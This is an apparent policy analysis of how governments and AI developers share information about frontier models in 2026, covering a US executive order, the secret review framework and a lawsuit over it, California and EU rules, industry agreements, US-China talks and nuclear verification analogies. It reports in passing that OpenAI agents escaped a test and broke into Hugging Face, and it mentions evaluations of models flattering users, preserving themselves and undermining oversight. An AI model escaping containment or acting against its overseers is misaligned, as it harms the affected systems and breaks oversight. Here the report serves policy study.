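President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, after alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the process it sets out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies draw up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The model then goes to "trusted partners" selected in collaboration with the government, and later to the public.

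The White House said the executive order was meant to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defences, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models. This resembles the 2024 design, in which defenders get a capability before attackers do.

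Under the order, information flows mainly towards the government. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore hand over its model and not find out everything the government learned about it. The NSA has a reason to be careful, since a detailed assessment might reveal its methods of attack. But the developer is best placed to fix a weak safeguard, and it needs to know about the weakness to do so.

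In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. According to the announcement, it had already begun collecting and ranking them. GOLD EAGLE is the nearest American equivalent of the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it handles software flaws, whereas their coordinator would receive reports about what models can do. The hypothetical laboratory could send the thirty flaws to GOLD EAGLE, but it would tell the NSA that one model had found them all, if it chose to take part.

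GOLD EAGLE also depends on a temporary law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, the law lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. An official said at the launch that the project would be in serious difficulty without the law. Companies are unlikely to set up routine reporting that relies on legal protection Congress renews for only a few months at a time.

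### How voluntary the system was

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led within ninety minutes to the worldwide suspension of public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy says the department used an export power that no government had previously used to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited set of trusted partners, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

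OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration and after the plan leaked to the press, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the resulting framework is voluntary in name only.

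These events could make companies either more or less forthcoming. A company that has seen the government halt a rival's product in ninety minutes has reason to cooperate early to avoid surprising officials. But it also has reason to describe its model as modestly as it honestly can, or to test it less thoroughly, because an alarming result might delay the launch. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that fear of enforcement discourages reports. A government can reduce that fear by stating in advance which results lead to which restrictions, but the Trump administration kept its thresholds secret.

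### The end of published evaluations

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, used to publish some of its findings, such as a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then wrote to two of the president's advisers about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

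Budd's letter gives reasons for both secrecy and publication. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was valuable and that foreign adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, show how Chinese models compare with American ones, and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

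His examples weaken the security case for a complete halt. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. An American report on their flaws doesn't reveal any American company's secrets. It could still reveal how CAISI elicits dangerous abilities, or help attackers choose the free model that suits them best. CAISI could deal with both problems by leaving out the methods and the most sensitive results.

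By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

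Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. But the 2024 design called for an independent, well-funded coordinator, and a developer deciding whether to trust the centre with an unreleased model would instead find a small staff, an acting head and an informal second line of reporting.

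The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include notifying the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the document defines an incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's controls. The document also has a category for near misses.

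A published definition helps developers decide what to report, as many of O'Brien's experts had wanted, but this one covers only misbehaviour. The invented laboratory's model found thirty flaws because its testers told it to, so this would not count as an incident. A developer could therefore follow the definition without telling anyone what its model can do.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to write the voluntary framework under which developers would submit their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and an official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House planned to show the details only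 to companies that took part.

Some of the contents leaked on the day of the briefing. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited several sources who said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models. The leak concerned rules rather than any model's capabilities, but it suggests that information shared confidentially with a group of competing companies may become public within a day.

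Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that developers who had not been briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. If so, secrecy would leave the government with less information, since it would learn about models from the companies it already knew well and miss an unexpected result at a smaller one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also found that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement.

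### The government's reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the testing process, for strong reasons. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions. A foreign government that knew the threshold could work out which attacks American officials fear most, and one that knew the results could use them to decide which model to steal.

The names of the trusted partners are also sensitive. Each partner has early access to a model that may be good at breaking into computers, so a public list would help thieves choose targets. The government has also said the names are sensitive because it derived them from confidential customer lists.

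Keeping the framework itself secret is harder to justify on these grounds, because it can explain who submits a model, when, and with what protections without revealing any test questions. A commentary in Semafor partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep that private. It also suggests that there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If so, publishing the framework would mostly reveal how undeveloped the process is. That might embarrass officials, but it would also help Congress decide whether the process needs more money or a firmer legal basis.

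### The lawsuit and the critics' objections

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for the programme. It said it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds. After ten days the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the resources to search for the records, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued four agencies on 1 September.

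The complaint is that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. A company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot find out why, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose the partners for security reasons or as a favour. The objection about favouritism does not depend on proof of wrongdoing, because early access to a leading model is commercially valuable and a government that grants it in secret cannot easily show that it did so fairly.

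The complaint also compares the government's conduct with the response to an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators learned from these reports but still cannot tell whether the government's secret review tests for the same failure. A defender of the government could reply that explaining a finished incident is safer than describing a capability that attackers could still use, though this is a stronger reason to withhold test results than to withhold the rules for testing.

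Groups that often disagree have backed publication. The consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The government answered the request on 30 October by withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the government's letter and its index of the records, which Protect Democracy had posted. There were 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

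- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners who could use a covered model before release

For the framework, the government relied partly on an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. But Protect Democracy's complaint says that officials acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. Perhaps the government classified some or all of it later, or the August statement was mistaken. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons are valid.

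The index shows that the system was in use. The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. Because the names come from laboratories' customer lists, an organisation that was not already a customer may have had little chance of selection. That would be a poor way to choose defenders, since the maintainers of a widely used free program might need early warning more than any paying customer. The index does not show whether the partners used their head start to repair anything.

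### Allies outside the process

Protect Democracy's complaint describes the 30 days of government access as exclusive, meaning that the developer gives nobody else the model during that time. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release by voluntary agreement with developers. If a developer planned to release a model 30 days after finishing it and the American government used the whole period, the British institute would have no time to test it first. The developer could postpone the release, but it would lose sales while its competitors caught up.

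According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unknown in October whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Even the 2025 design would have kept unreleased models from a large group of allies, though it allowed sharing them with a trusted one. But under the same design, the United States would by default share its standards for choosing and testing models. By withholding the framework, the American government kept back information that the design treated as safe to share and useful for building trust.

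The table sets out how each American arrangement changed what people knew, and what happened to trust where there is any sign of it.

| Arrangement | Who learned more | Who learned less or was left out | Visible effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | The NSA, other agencies and trusted partners | The public, and possibly the developer, which may not see the full assessment | Mixed: an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about vague criteria |
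| GOLD EAGLE | Agencies and the companies taking part | Anyone who wants to know which companies those are | No clear change |
| The halt to CAISI's publications | Nobody, though the White House may now hear more from its staff | Researchers, and businesses choosing a model | Fell: a senator from the president's own party objected |
| The August framework | Companies invited to the briefings | Smaller developers, allies, Congress and the public | Fell: it led to a lawsuit and a joint protest from left and right |

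This evidence comes mostly from critics, who have more reason to speak publicly than participants who value the private channel. However, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer wanted the centre to do more.

### Public rules for confidential reports

California and the European Union also let developers report in confidence, but under published rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety policies and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger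 security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why.

The confidential part goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The companies send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so a request like Protect Democracy's would fail in California too. But the reporting requirements are public, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

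The EU's AI Act binds companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter normally gives the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. It publishes a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. After a serious incident, its first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

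Both sets of rules give regulators information they could not previously demand and give the public a partial account. The developer writes that account and makes the initial decision about what to leave out, so its value depends on whether regulators compare it with the full version. It is too early to say whether either system has raised trust, and California has not yet published its first annual summary.

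Neither system does much to warn defenders. If the invented laboratory were in California, it might tell the Office of Emergency Services in its next quarterly summary that an internal model was finding serious flaws in widely used software. The office could pass this on to other agencies, but the law does not require it to contact the maintainers of the forty programs. The American framework gives some defenders earlier access to new models, but the other defenders cannot read the rules for that access.

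## What rival developers and rival governments have told each other

A developer's own government usually wants it to succeed, even when the two disagree about safety, but a competitor or foreign government may use what the developer discloses to overtake it. Even so, six large American companies agreed in 2025 to exchange some safety information, and the United States and China agreed in 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither agreement requires the parties to tell each other what their best unreleased models can do.

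### The agreement among six companies

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. All the members signed the Forum's agreement of March 2025. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what they could discuss, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

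- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or operating without human control.

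Companies have good reasons to share the first two kinds. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and an accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation. A warning about a jailbreak also reveals little about how strong the company's next model will be. The third kind is closer to what negotiators want to know. If the invented laboratory belonged to the Forum, it could tell the other members that its new model finds serious software flaws, and they could check their own models for the same skill.

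It would not have to tell them, because sharing is voluntary. Some important competitors, including Elon Musk's xAI and all Chinese developers, are also not members, so the foreign rival in the invented case would hear nothing through this agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this has helped them improve safety and security. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. These examples suggest that the agreement has been useful for repairing faults, but they do not show whether any member has changed its plans because it learned something surprising about a competitor's capabilities. The Forum is also describing its own programme, and outsiders cannot check the account because the exchanges are confidential.

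The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme for handling information from tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some of the information would be public, some would go to trusted networks of experts, and some would stay within the company. The scheme accounts for both the risk that the information itself will help an attacker and the risk that publishing it will draw attackers' attention to a promising idea. Member companies have therefore already accepted that one evaluation can have both a public and a confidential version.

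### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They switched off some external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model sees them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine human oversight. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

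OpenAI (2025) published its findings on the same day. In tests designed to get models to make up facts, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other look for faults in its models and publish the findings. Anthropic's researchers reported results favorable to OpenAI, which readers have more reason to believe than a company's praise of itself. But the tests covered only models already on sale, so neither company learned about the other's unreleased models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so some of them were already out of date. The tests also looked mostly at how models tend to behave, while a pacing agreement depends more on what models are able to do.

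The companies published their results, so the exercise does not show whether either would have believed a confidential report from the other. They were also in a commercial dispute at the time. *Wired* reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the end of July 2025, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Evidently the companies could continue to cooperate on testing without trusting each other much in other matters.

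### The pledges of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted his approval, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

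Amodei and Altman took their case to the UN Security Council later that month. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman called for companies and governments to share news of incidents quickly. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Amodei wanted countries to begin with a measure they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system.

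The pledge on evaluators is more specific than the pledge to slow down, because outsiders can see whether a company has let evaluators in. The pledge to slow down is harder to judge because, without an agreed measure of speed, a company could claim to have kept it after a pause of any length. Neither pledge entitles a competitor to any information. An embedded evaluator could tell each company roughly how far the other had got, but only if both gave permission, which might cause legal trouble.

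### What competition law allows

Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, even if they never discussed prices. Exchanging plans can also break the law, because a company that knows its rival has nothing ready until spring can charge more in the meantime or put less effort into its own product.

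Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by telling the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence and said that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular trade should take the argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

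In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pacing agreement would also be an agreement among competitors to limit technical progress, although its aim of making products safer might help its defenders in court.

Public statements also carry some risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call what the company would charge if its only rival cooperated. An AI executive who announces a slowdown on the condition that named competitors do the same is making a similar kind of statement. A company that commits itself unconditionally, as Anthropic did on evaluators, runs less risk.

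Sharing a jailbreak or a safety technique is much less likely to cause legal trouble, because it helps every company improve its product. This may be why the Forum's three categories leave out prices, release dates and planned training runs. Unfortunately, the law is most restrictive about sharing plans, which are among the most useful facts for a pacing agreement.

Governments could remove some of the risk in at least three ways:

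- **An exemption for certain facts.** The temporary US law on sharing cyber threats, on which the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends, also exempts such sharing from antitrust law while it is in force. The invented laboratory could use the exemption to send competitors details of the thirty flaws. The exemption might not cover the model's score, and would not cover an agreement to delay the model.
- **An agreement that the government sponsors.** The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
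- **An intermediary.** Each company could report to a government office or an independent evaluator, which would tell the others only whether someone had crossed an agreed threshold. Competitors would not see each other's scores or schedules.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections so that companies can share information responsibly. It also describes a looser arrangement in which a developer voluntarily tells a government agency about a new capability. This raises fewer problems under competition law, but competitors learn of the capability only if the government passes the information on.

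If an exemption lets companies discuss their speed of development, they could agree on a pace that suits them and keeps smaller firms behind. An exemption broad enough to cover release dates would need closer supervision than one that covered only dangerous test results, and the companies would have to publish the terms so that others could object.

### American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no agreement, and the two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping did agree that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

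The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. They presumably hope to learn the same things about the United States.

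US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg reports. In the same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The difference between the two messages fits Stasavage's theory that negotiators take a harder line in public than in private, although divisions within the administration could also explain it.

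A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel, according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises.

Bessent described the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He confirmed the plan for a direct line for the two governments to warn each other when something went badly wrong. He said they also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", but did not say they would exchange the test results.

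Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

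China's account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

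Outsiders therefore know of the military promise only from American officials. The two governments may also understand it differently. For example, an American official might think it requires a commander to approve each strike, while a Chinese official might think approval of the whole operation is enough. Putting the promise in writing, even confidentially, would give them a chance to discover any such difference before a crisis.

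### Warnings, methods and capabilities

A government can tell a rival that something has gone wrong, how it tests its models, or what its models can do. By late November 2026, the United States and China had made much more progress on some of these disclosures than on others.

| Kind of exchange | What the other government would learn | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | An AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and perhaps who is dealing with it | Agreed in September, but with no published threshold for what to report |
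| Testing methods | How the other side examines a model before release | Bessent expected an exchange, but neither side has announced one |
| Capabilities | What the other side's best models can do, including unreleased ones | Not part of any announced agreement |

In the invented case, the incident channel would carry nothing, because the model did no harm. The foreign government might learn through an exchange of testing methods how American testers choose programs and count attempts. It would learn about the score of thirty out of forty only through disclosure of capabilities.

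The categories can overlap. If a government warns a rival that an AI agent from one of its own companies has broken into a foreign hospital's computers, it also reveals that the agent can do this. A warning about a more impressive break-in reveals more, so a government might delay it or describe the incident vaguely. Within one country, a regulator can punish a company for doing either. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as usually running in one direction, from companies to an authority. The United States and China have no authority above them, so each can enforce the exchange of warnings only by threatening to stop sending its own.

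Agreeing on testing methods would be a modest but useful step. If both countries counted attempts and hints in the same way, they could compare any scores they later exchanged. General principles of good testing would be safer to share than detailed elicitation methods.

### What nuclear rivals exchanged

The United States and Russia exchanged much more information about their nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country gave the other a detailed account of its forces twice a year, and in between they exchanged thousands of notices about missiles that had moved or changed status.

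The public saw only part of this. Either government could publish the overall totals. In September 2022, for example, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,549. Each could also publish details of its own forces, but needed the other's agreement to publish detailed data it had received. Exact site coordinates and diagrams had to stay secret unless both agreed otherwise. The public could therefore see whether each country claimed to be within the limits, but only the other government had the details needed to check the claim.

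Inspectors checked the details on up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with its warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Small samples were enough to deter cheating. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on 5 of the 50 missiles at a base. Inspectors who chose one missile at random would have a 10% chance of finding a violation. Over ten such visits, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This works because inspectors can count a missile's warheads by sight, and the count shows whether the number the hosts declared for that missile is correct.

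The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a different arrangement to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country reports its material to the agency, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and install seals and cameras. The agency's standard agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and bars it from passing what it learns to other states, apart from limited reports to its governing board. It can publish summaries if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. If the agency cannot confirm that all the material is accounted for, it can tell the board, which can alert the UN Security Council.

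An AI agreement could copy this combination of secret details and public warnings. A company would give its results to an international inspector in confidence, and other governments would hear only if something appeared to be wrong. But both nuclear arrangements relied on several conditions that are mostly absent for AI.

The first was that the agreement covered objects that were easy to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount someone would need for a first bomb. Inspectors can count AI chips, but they cannot tell from the number of chips how capable a model is. Better prompting can also make the same model more capable, and a copy of its weights fits on a few hard drives.

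The second is inspection. Under New START, American and Russian officials inspected each other's missiles in person. No announced agreement lets the United States or China inspect the other's AI laboratories, and the evaluators embedded at the companies work for neither government.

New START also depended on reciprocity. The two arsenals were similar in size and had the same limits, so each side gave and received about the same kind of information. But Bessent says American AI laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Chinese officials may suspect that any exchange will help preserve that lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

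A country needs years to build a new missile force, so accounts twice a year were frequent enough. An AI developer can train or improve a model much faster, so an account from six months ago might describe a system it no longer uses. But knowing how many warheads a rival has does not make it easier to build one, and a bare test score likewise does not make it easier to build a model. Scores are therefore a better candidate for exchange than methods or weights.

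### Whether the exchanges built trust

An exchange has built trust if it leads a party to take a risk it would otherwise have refused, such as slowing down, dropping a restriction or admitting inspectors. New START provides little evidence of this. The United States and Russia kept exchanging data despite poor relations after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, a year after its full invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and the United States then withheld its detailed data. For about a decade, the exchange had let two distrustful governments plan with better information, but it could not continue once one of them no longer wanted it.

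Argentina and Brazil offer a more encouraging example. Both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and suspected each other of seeking a bomb. In 1983 Argentina privately told Brazil that it had learned to enrich uranium, shortly before telling the public. Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant in July 1987, and that September Brazil told Argentina that it too could enrich uranium before announcing it publicly. Argentina's president visited a Brazilian enrichment plant in April 1988, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

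In this case, private disclosure of a capability came before real concessions, and each government soon made the capability public. The rival got a short warning and a sign of respect, and the public still learned the main fact. But the disclosures were only one cause of the improvement in relations. The countries had already settled a dispute over dams on a shared river, civilian governments had replaced military ones in both, and neither had a bomb to give up. The case suggests that private disclosure can help rivals whose relations are already improving, but it is weaker evidence about rivals whose relations are getting worse.

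No AI developer appears to have said publicly yet that it delayed a model because of something a competitor told it in confidence, although the Forum's members have exchanged information and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models. Such a decision might stay secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it has never happened. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a clearer case of one company following another, but it came after a public announcement.

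The American and Chinese governments have kept talking while restricting each other's access to technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China objected. The measure suggests that the talks had not made American officials more willing to risk Chinese progress in AI. The talks may still have made it easier for the two governments to warn each other of an accident, which requires a working channel and some shared interest in avoiding harm. They would need much more trust in each other to accept a cap on development. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with no announced plan to exchange capability information.

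## How disclosure without context leads to overreaction

Without an exchange of capability information, the United States and China learn about each other's models mainly from announcements, news reports, leaks and spying. A news report often gives a striking number and leaves out the context. In the invented case, a foreign government that heard only "thirty out of forty" might conclude that the laboratory could break into almost anything. It might then walk out of the pacing talks and start a crash programme. If it also heard that the model found only six flaws with one attempt and no hint, it might keep negotiating.

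An overreaction is a response larger than the disclosed facts justify. People can rarely tell at the time whether a response is an overreaction, because those who react usually lack the context to interpret the facts correctly. The developer knows more, but it wants everyone to stay calm, so outsiders have reason to discount its reassurances.

It is fairer to judge a government's response by whether it made sense given what the government knew, or could easily have found out, before it acted than by what happened afterward. Suppose a new capability has a 5% chance of causing 100 points of harm, and a temporary ban would prevent that harm but cause 3 points of harm itself. The ban is justified because it prevents an expected 5 points of harm. But in 95 cases out of 100 nothing would have happened anyway, and critics will call the ban an overreaction.

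### Why a public number gets too much weight

Even calm, sensible people can overreact. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that they give public information too much weight when they want to act as others do. Investors, for example, don't want to be the last to sell, and ministers don't want to look complacent beside their counterparts abroad.

In the model, everyone wants to estimate the same fact. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees one public estimate. Both contain random errors. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means smaller errors. Each person then chooses an action and wants it to be close to both the truth and the average of others' actions. The coordination motive, *r*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each person cares about matching the others.

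Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public estimate this weight:

public precision ÷ (public precision + private precision)

With a coordination motive, the weight becomes:

public precision ÷ [public precision + (1 − r) × private precision]

Suppose the public precision is 1, the private precision is 3 and *r* is 0.6. The public estimate should have a weight of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, but its actual weight is 1 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.45.

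Suppose several allied governments are preparing for a rival's lead in AI. The true lead is two months, which is also the average of their secret intelligence estimates. Then a published test score suggests a lead of ten months. If the governments gave the score its proper weight, they would on average prepare for a lead of four months. But each also wants to keep in step with the others, so they prepare for an average of 5.6 months.

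Governments give the score extra weight because they are also guessing what their allies believe. Each government knows that its allies have seen the score, but it does not know what their spies have told them. The score is therefore a better guide to the allies' beliefs than to the rival's actual lead. In the example, a government gives the score a weight of 0.25 when it estimates the lead, 0.44 when it estimates what its allies believe, and 0.58 when it estimates what they think their own allies believe.

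In Morris and Shin's model, people who gain by matching others' actions do so at someone else's expense, so society as a whole benefits only when actions are close to the truth. They found that a more precise public estimate can make society worse off, because people rely on it so heavily that its errors do more damage.

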